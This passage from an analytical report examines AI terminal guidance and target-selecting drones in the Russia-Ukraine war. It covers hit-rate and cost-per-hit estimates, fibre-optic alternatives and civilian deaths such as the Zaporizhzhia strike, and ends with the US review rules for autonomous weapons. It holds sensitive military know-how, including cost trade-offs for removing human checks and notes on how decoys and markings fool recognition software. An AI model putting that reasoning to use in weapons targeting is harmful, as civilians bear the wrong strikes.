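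The second widely repeated figure comes from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes a roughly $70 guidance module. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade using his products had raised its hit rate from 20% to 80%. He called the results preliminary. The article leaves out who counted the hits, how many sorties the brigade flew and what it attacked. A company is more likely to publicise its most successful customer than an average one. Bondar, whose own report gives similar numbers, suspected that marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

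The choice of targets alone could produce a large bias. Guidance works best on big vehicles in the open, and a sensible pilot will save the guided drones for those. Their hit rate will then look better than that of ordinary drones sent after dugouts and men in tree lines, even if the software adds nothing. Counting only the flights in which the pilot locked on to a target would exaggerate the benefit further, because it leaves out every drone lost on the way. In a before-and-after comparison, any improvement in radios, batteries or training over the same months would also look like a benefit of the module. A fair test would fit the modules to randomly chosen drones within one unit and count every launch.

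Jajcay's statistics allow a rough estimate of what guidance could achieve. If it had saved every drone that his team lost to enemy jamming, and those drones had then succeeded as often as the rest, the hit rate would have risen from 43% to 62%. To do better, the software would also have to correct mistakes that pilots make with a working link, which it may well do. CSIS notes that the signal can arrive two to three seconds late, which makes a fast vehicle very hard to hit by hand, whereas software on the drone does not have to wait. A large improvement is therefore believable, but a fourfold one is more likely for a unit of beginners than for a team like Jajcay's.

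### Failures at the front

Other accounts from the same period were much less enthusiastic. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025. It cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who, after almost two years of testing drones with image-based guidance, still called the technology "raw". In his experience, it normally worked on longer-range winged drones but only "mediocrely" on the small drones used along the front. Crews struggled to get quadcopters within range of a target, the software had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres away.

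Bondar's report gives a recognition range of about 1 kilometre in combat. The difference probably reflects better cameras on some drones and companies' tendency to describe their best results. The range matters because the pilot has to lock on before the jamming starts. If the jammer reaches 300 metres and the drone flies at 20 metres per second, the pilot has 35 seconds to lock on with a recognition range of 1 kilometre, but only 5 seconds with a range of 400 metres.

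Jamming sometimes cuts a drone's link before the pilot has found a target, and terminal guidance cannot help in that case. The chief executive of another Ukrainian manufacturer said in 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line rather than beside the targets, which made it hard to keep contact with a drone after launch.

The software also made mistakes after locking on. Video published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet, a winged loitering munition, locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning aside at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. Heorhii Volkov, a Ukrainian drone commander, said in CEPA's *Ukraine's AI drones hunt the enemy* that trees could confuse the software and that it sometimes mistook glinting puddles for vehicles, so his operators double-checked the targets it locked on to.

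A drone that hits debris by mistake is wasted, but the same mistake on a road with civilian traffic could kill someone, even though the pilot chose a lawful target. Double-checking can catch a bad lock while the pilot still has a picture, but it can't prevent a good lock from shifting to another object after the link is lost. A force that uses terminal guidance therefore relies on software to stay on the target. This is a narrower task than choosing a target, but failing at it can still lead to an attack on the wrong one.

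These accounts can be reconciled with the high hit rates, because a few units could have been doing very well with equipment that most crews had never used. Ukraine had nearly 2 million drones under contract in 2024, and according to Breaking Defense only 10,000 of them, about 0.5%, definitely had AI guidance. Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. If half the drones hit four times as often and the rest stay the same, the total number of hits rises by a factor of 2.5, so Breaking Defense's estimate of "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" is too high.

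Pavlov and Hunder reported that by November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of guidance systems and installed some of them in thousands of drones, although people in the industry said the software often still needed improvement. In July 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, published in the newsletter Trench Art, described terminal guidance as widespread on FPV drones since 2025 and the jamming problem that Jajcay had faced as largely solved.

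### What a hit costs

At Jajcay's price of $500 a sortie and a hit rate of 20%, each hit takes five sorties and costs $2,500. A $70 module raises the price of a sortie to $570. If the hit rate then rises to 80%, each hit takes 1.25 sorties and costs about $713.

The hit rates are doubtful, so the table repeats the calculation with more cautious ones. It uses the midpoint of each range that CSIS gives. The row for Jajcay's team assumes that guidance prevents only the losses caused by enemy jamming, and the figures in the last row are invented.

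| Case | Hit rate without and with guidance | Sorties per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fourth Law, one brigade | 20% → 80% | 5 → 1.25 | $2,500 → $713 |
| CSIS, general figures | 15% → 75% | 6.7 → 1.3 | $3,333 → $760 |
| CSIS, skilled pilots | 40% → 75% | 2.5 → 1.3 | $1,250 → $760 |
| Jajcay's team | 43% → 62% | 2.3 → 1.6 | $1,163 → $919 |
| A small gain | 20% → 25% | 5 → 4 | $2,500 → $2,280 |

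The module is worth buying in every row. It adds 14% to the cost of a sortie, so it pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by more than 14%, for example from 20% to 23%. An army can doubt the manufacturers' numbers and still be right to buy their modules. Including the crew's pay, which could come to $536 a sortie, lowers the improvement needed, because the module then adds a smaller percentage to the total cost.

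These improvements all leave a human choosing the target. By The Fourth Law's figures, guidance saves $1,787 in drones and explosives per hit. A drone that never missed would cost $570 per hit, so perfect software could save only another $143. Guidance therefore provides about 93% of the possible saving without letting the machine select targets.

The remaining incentive to remove the person is to save labour, since a crew still has to find the target and fly the drone to it. At $536 a sortie and a hit rate of 80%, the crew's pay comes to $670 per hit, almost as much as the drones cost. Terminal guidance reduces the labour needed but does not eliminate it. A Ukrainian instructor told CSIS that people could learn to operate drones with autonomous functions in hours, or even minutes. The instructor was probably describing learning to use the guidance, not learning to fly.

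Cost per hit also doesn't measure how useful each hit is. Jajcay found that the vast majority of his team's sorties were against targets that another weapon had already struck, usually a mortar or a bomb dropped by a reusable drone. Fewer than one in ten sorties did something only an FPV drone could do. Terminal guidance also lowers the cost of hitting a wrecked vehicle again, but skipping that strike would save more money.

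Fewer misses may benefit people near the front. At a hit rate of 20%, four drones miss for every one that hits, many of them still carrying live explosives, compared with one miss for every four hits at 80%. Each miss by a guided drone could still be more dangerous if drones that lose their lock on a target tend to hit another vehicle rather than a field. None of the published hit rates distinguishes between these two kinds of miss.

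### Keeping the pilot connected by cable

The Institute for the Study of War found that both armies turned to fibre-optic drones in 2024 and early 2025 while they were having trouble with their guidance software. The pilot's commands and the camera's picture travel through a thin glass cable that the drone unrolls behind it. Armies had used wire-guided weapons for decades, and because the idea was simple, these drones were easier to produce in quantity than reliable software.

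The fibre-optic cable protects both the attack and the pilot's ability to call it off, because the pilot has a clear picture and can steer away until the last moment. It also allows attacks that radio drones can rarely manage. The leader of a Ukrainian FPV team told the Kyiv Independent that fibre-optic drones were very good for flying in forests and for entering a large shed or hangar to see what was inside. Jajcay describes crews landing one beside a road and waiting several hours for a vehicle to pass, which is possible because the drone has no radio transmitter to drain its battery. The pilot may spend an entire shift watching one stretch of road, so the cable does not increase the number of drones one person can supervise.

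Russia used fibre-optic drones in its Kursk region, which Ukrainian troops had entered in August 2024. According to the Atlantic Council, the drones helped make the Ukrainian position there unsustainable, and Ukraine withdrew in March 2025 after losing 25% more vehicles than Russia. The analysis of where Russia used the drones relies on strike videos that Russian war bloggers chose to publish, so it is better evidence that the drones mattered in Kursk than of how often they succeeded.

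A cable keeps the pilot able to prevent harm, but some pilots do not want to. The Institute for the Study of War notes that a United Nations inquiry found that Russian drone attacks on civilians in southern Ukraine, called a "human safari", amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

The cable's length limits the drone's range. UNITED24 Media's *Can fiber optic drones be stopped* lists versions that reach 5, 10, 20 and up to 40 or 50 kilometres. In Ukrinform's *Ukrainian fiber-optic drones reach strike range of over 40 kilometers*, the minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that the range had doubled from 20 kilometres in three months. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones fly 50 km on fiber optic cable* reports that in December 2025 a manufacturer released footage of strikes at 50 kilometres.

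A longer cable needs a bigger, heavier spool, which needs a larger drone. The spool's bulk also makes the drone easy to spot, according to The Moscow Times' *A revolution in drone warfare* (2026). The pilot has to avoid snagging the cable on obstacles and cannot circle a target or double back without risking a tangle. Jajcay never flew a cable-guided drone himself, but several operators he spoke to resisted using them. A squad commander quoted by DroneXL (2025) expected each operator to have five or six failed missions. The Institute for the Study of War reported that in October 2025 a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv observed that the Russians facing it still flew mostly radio-controlled drones because they lacked trained operators. Keeping a human connected by cable thus worsened the shortage of skilled operators.

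In April 2025 a fibre-optic drone cost about $800, according to DroneXL, and the explosive and other supplies added $100, for a total of about $900 per sortie. At that price, it costs less per hit than a radio drone that hits 20% of the time, provided its own hit rate is above 36%. This helps to explain why both armies bought so many while guidance software was unreliable. But even a fibre-optic drone that never misses costs more per hit than a guided drone that hits 80% of the time. If the guided drone hits only 62% of the time, the rate estimated for Jajcay's team, the fibre-optic drone would have to hit 98% of the time to match its cost per hit.

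Terminal guidance that works therefore costs less per hit than the cable, but the cable lets a person call off the attack in its final seconds. In the first section's invented example, a human check prevented $5,000 of expected harm per attack. If a tenth of that benefit comes from the final seconds, being able to call off the attack then is worth $500, more than the $330 difference in cost between a fibre-optic sortie and a guided one. But a commander who expects to answer for only a hundredth of the harm would value it at $5 and choose the guidance module.

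The difference in price has since grown. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in 404 Media's *War and data centers are driving up the cost* (2026) said in May 2026 that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from $300 to $2,500. At that price, a single sortie by a long-range fibre-optic drone costs more than each hit by a radio drone with a 20% hit rate. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported a rise from about $4 to $30 per kilometre since the spring, according to Nikolaev (2026), *Стало известно, что осложнит выпуск дронов на Украине*, in the Russian state outlet Vesti. That raises the cost of 20 kilometres of cable from $80 to $600. The two sets of prices don't match, probably because they come from different buyers and a finished spool costs more than bare fibre, but both show a steep increase.

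Much of the fibre comes from China, and Russia and Ukraine compete for it. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* reported that they also compete with builders of AI data centres, and that one Ukrainian firm was paying ten times as much as before. Ukraine has begun making its own spools, but it still needs the glass.

It is less clear how far the prices have reduced the use of fibre-optic drones. The soldier quoted by 404 Media said that crews were flying them less than before, and the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) described Ukraine as far less reliant on them than Russia. Yet in less than four months of 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry delivered 92% as many as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total*. In September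 2026, Vivdych's *20% to 70%* reported that they made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is one part of Ukraine's forces, so its share may be unusually high, but the delivery figures suggest that use was still growing at least in early 2026.

Crews can also use fibre-optic and radio drones together. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the Center for Naval Analyses, told DroneXL that fibre-optic drones often go in first to destroy jammers so that cheaper radio drones can follow. An army that does this needs the expensive cable for only some of its attacks. Where the jammers survive, each increase in the price of fibre makes it more tempting to let the radio link drop and have software fly the last kilometre.

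## Ukraine and Russia, 2025 to 2026: drones that choose their own targets

Terminal guidance leaves the choice of target to a person. In March 2025, CSIS found that Ukraine's AI systems typically did not find, select and attack targets by themselves. By December 2026, both armies had used drones whose software selects the target, within limits people set beforehand.

| Drone | Who sets the area and target type | What the software decides | Can anyone stop it? | Evidence |
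|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2U, a Russian loitering munition | Planners load a route, and developers train the software on types of target | Which object to attack | Not in versions from late 2025 | Good that it has no radio link, weaker that it selects targets |
| Molniya, a Russian attack drone, in a test version | Operators choose a site, such as a petrol station | Which object at the site to hit | No | Good, from wreckage and code |
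| Hornet and similar Ukrainian long-range drones | An operator flies the drone to a grid square | Which vehicle or other equipment to attack | Probably, while the link works | Official descriptions and video |
| Bumblebee, a Ukrainian front-line drone | The unit that launches it, using a stored library of targets | Which object matches the library | Probably, if a pilot is connected | A brigade's own statement |
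| Ukrainian interceptor drones | Air-defence crews | How to recognise and chase a drone | Yes, under ministry rules | Good that they work, thin on how much they decide |

### The V2U

Russia first used the V2U drone in combat in February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence directorate claims the drone can search for and select targets by itself. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has inspected captured V2Us, said in May 2025 that Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day.

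At that time an operator could also fly the V2U by hand over the mobile phone network. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 report by Kateryna Bondar, says that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, while those intercepted in October and November could not communicate with an operator. Without a modem, the V2U gave Ukraine no control signal to jam, but Russia could no longer call off an attack. The Harpy's crews accepted the same limitation decades earlier, but the Harpy attacked radars, whereas the V2U looks for vehicles, infrastructure and people.

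The missing modem shows that nobody was steering, but not that the drone was choosing targets, since a drone flying to stored coordinates needs no radio either. The evidence that it chose targets is its onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, and the image-recognition software it reportedly runs. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* is more cautious, because the claim depends on how well the developers trained the software. Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian specialists, whose government wants tighter controls on Western chips, although they have had the best access to the wreckage.

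In May 2025, seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. According to Beskrestnov, they detected vehicles outside a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, formed a circle and dived. CSIS treats this as a case of drones leaving a planned mission and selecting new targets as a group. But V2Us still had modems then, so an operator could have seen the crowd and ordered the attack.

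In the Long War Journal article, John Hardie suggests two explanations that assume the software did choose what to attack. It may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its developers may have set it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides drive them. Better recognition would help only in the first case, because in the second the software did what its developers wanted.

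A Ukrainian general has made a similar claim about the MS001, a version of the Shahed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. The evidence is much weaker, with little more than his word and the presence of the same Nvidia computer to support the claim.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone flying toward a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to the station and choose the exact target there, most likely propane tanks. Bondar told him that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

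The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of the half-dozen in the fatal group was transmitting. The computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian officials could read its stored terrain images and its code, which they said listed the kinds of target the drone would attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules in two other drones were Jetson Orins. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) notes that the published photographs do not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The evidence that Russia was testing such drones in the city is therefore stronger than the evidence that the drone that killed them was one.

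We can learn little about recognition errors from this case. People chose the petrol station as the target, and local air-defence officials say Russia has been aiming its test drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as at military recruitment centres. The software may have recognised the tanks correctly and failed to steer around the wall. A pilot attacking the station would have put the same people in danger, but could have turned away on seeing Bubynets running. Nobody could make this drone turn away after it was launched.

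### Searching a grid square

Ukraine's best-documented target-selecting drones attack supply lines up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* relays the defence ministry's description of how they work. An operator flies the drone to an assigned grid square, where onboard software takes over. The software scans the ground for military equipment it has learned to recognise, chooses a target and puts the drone into a dive.

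The Hornet, designed by the American company Swift Beat, appears to work this way. Euromaidan Press (2026) reported in April that it recognises military targets in its camera's picture and can complete an attack if weather, terrain or jamming cuts the link. Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps has published footage of the operators' displays, which suggests that they see the camera's picture while the link works. Trench Art's *Ukraine Has A Truck-Hunting A.I. Drone* (2026) reports that the Hornet appears to communicate through a radio network supported by Starlink satellites. An operator with a live picture can presumably call off an attack, much as a Harop's operator can, but nobody can do so if the link fails inside the grid square.

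President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had quadrupled its strikes beyond 20 kilometres between February and April 2026, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). Hornets carried out only some of those strikes. Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026) reported that by May so many Hornets were searching for Russian lorries that they sometimes crossed paths.

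Ukraine has also tested drones with much looser limits. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* repeats an account that the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy gave New Scientist. He said that about two years earlier, Ukrainians had launched ten "Terminator" quadcopters near Bakhmut with no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the quadcopters had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. His statements are the only public evidence for the attack. If his description is accurate, the choice of area was the only protection for anyone who happened to be there.

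Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said the country's forces were testing target-selecting systems in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza wrote in August 2026 that nobody had reported deaths from those tests. The tests seem to conflict with the ministry's rules, which, according to UNITED24 Media, prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets. The ministry's description of its grid-search drones doesn't mention anyone confirming the target after the software takes over, though an operator may do so while the link works.

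### At the front

It is harder to tell how much the software decides in the smaller drones that crews use along the front. Despite its headline, Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator", October 2026) quotes a description of a drone that still has a pilot. The pilot may not see the target at all, according to the quote, but the AI detects it from a kilometre away and guides the drone in with a square on the screen. A pilot in that position may still be able to abort, but is supervising in name only, with no independent way to tell whether the software has picked the right object.

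The Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that its Bumblebee drones, also from Swift Beat, could pick out a particular target from a stored library, lock on and attack it. They could do this with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). Crews may still keep a pilot connected on most flights.

Other accounts suggest that full autonomy remained uncommon. Experts told Komersant Ukrainian in June that drones like the Terminators were not yet in wide use, and УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported in September that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. In August, For-UA reported that Ukraine's state drone market offered 46 AI products and that the defence ministry wanted machine vision and AI on every front-line drone. Those products include modules for terminal guidance and image stabilisation, so not all of them select targets.

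### Why selection is harder than steering

Selecting a target is harder than steering toward one because the software must determine what the object is, whose side it is on and whether attacking it is still lawful, rather than just keep it in view. The enemy also has every reason to mislead the software.

Ukraine's defence ministry says its software can distinguish real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. The ministry has published no test results, and a good decoy can imitate all three. Russian crews have painted vehicles with zebra stripes to confuse recognition software. Stripes probably make a vehicle easier for a person to spot, so crews who use them may be more worried about software than about pilots.

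It is even harder to tell which side a captured vehicle belongs to, because it looks the same after it changes hands. Both armies also use many of the same Soviet designs. Uniforms are no more reliable. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025) reports a Ukrainian pilot's account of Russian soldiers attacking his unit's positions in Ukrainian uniforms. A person at a command post may know from radio reports which side holds a captured vehicle, but a drone without a link can use only its camera and whatever its crew loaded before launch.

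Behaviour matters more than appearance in identifying soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. AI Frontiers reports that Russia has sent men on crutches and in wheelchairs back into combat, sometimes to draw fire, so a crutch does not show that a man has stopped fighting. Surrender requires someone to notice the soldier's signal and hold fire, so soldiers cannot surrender to a drone that has no link to an operator and no software that can recognise the signal.

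Limiting the software to tanks would protect most civilians, but it would also spare most of an army's supply lorries, which are the main targets of the grid-search drones. To destroy the lorries, a commander has to let the software attack a type of vehicle that civilians also use.

Human judgement is an imperfect standard of comparison. According to AI Frontiers, Ukraine changed its drone training after Russian troops began disguising themselves, and crews now treat fairly ambiguous targets as threats. Human checks therefore prevent fewer wrong attacks than before, which lowers Δe in the break-even condition for supervision.

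### Wrong strikes and the number of attacks

No one has published figures for how often any of these drones selects the wrong target. Hit rates don't measure this, because a drone that selects and strikes a civilian car still scores a hit. If the drones fly without a link, even the army that launches them may not know how often they choose wrongly. Nobody sees what a V2U attacks unless another drone is watching, and after the Terminator test the operators had to send more drones to find out.

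The public evidence is a few incidents and some testimony. Illia, a Ukrainian National Guard soldier who called automated guidance "awesome", told AI Frontiers that he had seen it lock on to a target "regardless of whether it's a civilian vehicle or not". He did not say how often this happened.

Wrong strikes increase with the number of attacks, whatever each drone costs. If we assume that software picks the wrong target in 1% of attacks, an army that makes 1,000 attacks a day carries out ten wrong strikes a day. The table applies that rate to drone prices from CSIS.

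| Drone and price | Wrong strikes in 1,000 attacks | Attacks that $300,000 buys | Wrong strikes for $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Molniya, $300 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Molniya with better optics and a satellite link, $5,000 | 10 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Lancet, $50,000 | 10 | 6 | 0.06 |

For the same money, the cheapest drone produces about 170 times as many wrong strikes as the Lancet because the army can afford more attacks. It also hits far more lawful targets, so the ratio of wrong strikes to right ones stays the same, but people living near the front are exposed to the total number of wrong strikes. At the first section's invented figure of $5 million per wrong attack, ten wrong attacks do $50 million of harm, while all 1,000 basic Molniyas cost $300,000.

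A thousand attacks a day is realistic. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces struck 53,755 targets in July 2026, or about 1,730 a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone force hit 53,755 Russian targets in July* (2026). People probably chose most of those targets. If software had chosen them all with a 1% error rate, it would have picked the wrong target about 540 times.

Even a measured error rate of 1% could mislead, because a test might count errors per vehicle seen instead of errors per attack. Suppose the software mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones, recognises 90% of military vehicles and attacks everything it identifies as military. On a road where half the vehicles are military, about 1% of its attacks would hit civilians. If only 5% were military, about 17% would. The same drone would therefore be much more dangerous to civilians on the roads around Donetsk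 than on a track that only soldiers use. Donetsk is a large city, and the 1st Azov Corps says its drones constantly watch the city's supply routes.

Human checks are hardest when many targets appear at once, or when the drone that found a target has no link through which to ask for approval. The weekly number of targets is a smaller obstacle. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* notes that Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that searches for targets, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and argues that such numbers stretch human oversight to breaking point. But if each check took two minutes, 12,000 checks would take 400 hours, which is a week's work for ten people, and an army can staff that.

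### Interceptor drones

The case for letting software choose targets is strongest when the targets are other drones. Ukraine began deploying piloted interceptor drones against Russia's Shaheds in August 2025, according to a New York Times report reproduced in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (JL, 2026). By June 2026, AI-driven systems had brought down dozens of Russian drones. UNITED24 Media credits all interceptors together with nearly 30% of aerial kills and says that AI assistance has raised success rates to as much as 95%. The 95% figure is a best case, and the remaining 5% are presumably mostly misses rather than attacks on the wrong aircraft.

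The ministry's rules still require a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception. A photograph published with Amy McAuliffe's September 2026 article in Salon shows a soldier flying an interceptor by remote control that month. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that would need people only at the last step.

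That last step may be very short. A drone flying at 200 kilometres per hour covers a kilometre in 18 seconds. If six arrive together, one operator has three seconds for each, and a delay could let a warhead reach a block of flats.

A mistake is also likely to do less harm. An interceptor that picks the wrong drone usually destroys a friendly machine with nobody on board. This is an unusual case where using cheap machines makes a wrong strike less harmful, because the target is also a cheap machine.

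The exceptions are falling debris and crewed aircraft, like the two that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003. Ten mistakes in 1,000 interceptions would be tolerable if they destroyed only drones, but hitting even one helicopter could kill several people. A force could reduce that risk by keeping crewed aircraft out of the area and limiting interceptors to targets of a certain size, speed and height. It would also have to prevent an interceptor that loses its target from picking a new one on the ground.

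### Whether to take the person out

Ukrainians who want drones to have more autonomy mainly cite the danger to crews and unreliable radio links. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the government agency Brave1, told Euromaidan Press that the agency was preparing for a front line with no connection between pilot and drone. He said the share of drones hitting their targets was falling. Russia also hunts drone pilots, so a drone that needs no pilot nearby could save Ukrainian lives.

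Drone makers and soldiers also worry about falling behind an enemy that accepts fewer restraints. Illia said Ukraine should respond in kind when Russia violates the norms of warfare. Fear of falling behind is a reason to match Russia's technology, but it doesn't make strikes on civilians useful to Ukraine, least of all in occupied cities, where the civilians are Ukrainian.

Supporters of autonomy also make a humanitarian argument. Kramer reports that some experts would require weapons to have AI, because an artillery shell or an unguided bomb cannot check what it is about to hit. This is a good reason to replace shells with drones that can break off an attack, but a weaker reason to replace piloted drones with autonomous ones, since a pilot can break off an attack too.

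Many Ukrainians who work with these systems want to keep a person in the loop. LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026) reports that the defence ministry's new AI centre favours a human-in-the-loop approach and does not see complete autonomy as the issue. Vasyl, who commands a drone unit, told AI Frontiers that AI should only guide munitions to coordinates entered in advance. Danilo, a soldier in another brigade, wanted a human in every process. Bondar told GZERO Media that the human in the loop is "more like a safety measure" for Ukraine. This safety reason would weaken if target recognition became reliable, but an objection to machines deciding whom to kill would remain.

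Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human-in-the-loop idea was "a nonsensical argument". He said that operators are under constant pressure to defer to the software, and that a pilot who correctly overrules it changes nothing. He is probably right about the pressure, but a pilot who rejects a civilian car as a target has prevented that strike, even if nobody corrects the software afterwards.

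In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026), an expert on weapons technology, fears that battlefield incentives will completely push aside human decisions about proportionate force and protecting civilians. She accepts that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but thinks hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years.

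The V2U supports her concern, since Russia removed its modem within months of the attack on Velykyi Burluk. The Hornet apparently still has a video link to its operator, which suggests that jamming does not force an army to remove the link. But the link requires a radio on each drone and an operator's attention, which are what an army has most reason to do without on its cheapest drones.

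## Rules on human judgment, from the 2012 US directive to the Geneva conference of November 2026

US policy allows a drone to search a grid square and choose its own target if senior officials approve the design and a commander takes responsibility for using it. Most parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons want firmer limits in a binding treaty, but in November 2026 they failed to persuade Russia and the United States to start negotiating one.

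### What the US directive requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main rule on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop for every attack, although many people believe it does. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and sets out the steps for approving one.

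The Congressional Research Service explains that the required judgment is about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander can exercise that judgment before launch. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) interprets the directive more strictly, as requiring that commanders and operators be able to intervene and override the weapon when necessary. But the directive treats weapons that an operator can override as only one kind of autonomous weapon. The stricter reading has some support in the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to weapons. One principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. A drone without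 a radio, like the later versions of Russia's V2U, could meet that principle only by detecting its own errors and stopping. The directive leaves open whether that would be enough.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a "specific target group". Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank. An operator who approves ten parked aircraft together has therefore selected the targets, while one who sends a drone to attack whatever lorries it finds has not. These distinctions remain in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, though he would update the Pentagon's definitions rather than replace them.

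The 2012 version explicitly required that if communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could not attack a target that an operator had not already selected. The 2023 version drops that rule, but its definitions lead to a similar result. A jammed drone may fly on to the target its pilot marked, but if its designers intend it to pick a new target by itself, it is an autonomous weapon and needs approval as one. The policy therefore allows what Scharre calls a "fail-deadly" weapon only after a review.

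A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time, area and other limits must break it off or get more input from the operator. A jammed drone can't get that input, so it must break off. But if a civilian car stops beside the target after the link fails, the drone may still be within all its limits, in which case this rule doesn't require it to break off.

### Who approves an autonomous weapon

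Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

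In the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before the second review, testers must assess the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to fool it, and show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers examine the weapon at both stages.

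Semi-autonomous weapons do not need these reviews. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they target equipment rather than people and defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each response. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. The last exemption is for non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic interference, against equipment. Limiting targets to equipment makes a mistake less likely to kill a civilian, but people can be inside the equipment, as they were in the two friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003.

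If US forces used the kinds of drone that have appeared in Ukraine, the directive would treat them as follows.

| Drone | Category | Senior reviews |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone that a pilot steers all the way to the target | Outside the directive | None |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Semi-autonomous | None |
| Supervised interceptor defending a staffed base against drones | Autonomous but exempt | None |
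| Drone that searches a grid square for lorries | Autonomous | Two |
| Drone designed to pick a new target if its link fails | Autonomous | Two |

None of these categories depends on price, so a $500 quadcopter that hunts for lorries needs the same two reviews as a $50 million aircraft that does.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", but the Pentagon must still test the weapon and have lawyers examine it. Congress has mostly responded by asking for information. The Congressional Research Service lists three requirements: the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and notify Congress of any waiver. Committees can object after reading these reports, but none of the requirements makes the Pentagon wait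 for their consent.

### Reviewing drones that change every few months

Two senior reviews are a small burden for an aircraft that takes ten years to develop, but a larger one for cheap drones, which participants at CSET's conference on Ukraine said may become outdated in three months. Suppose a force has ten types of target-selecting drone and changes each substantially every three months. If every change required both reviews, officials would face 80 reviews a year, or about three every two weeks.

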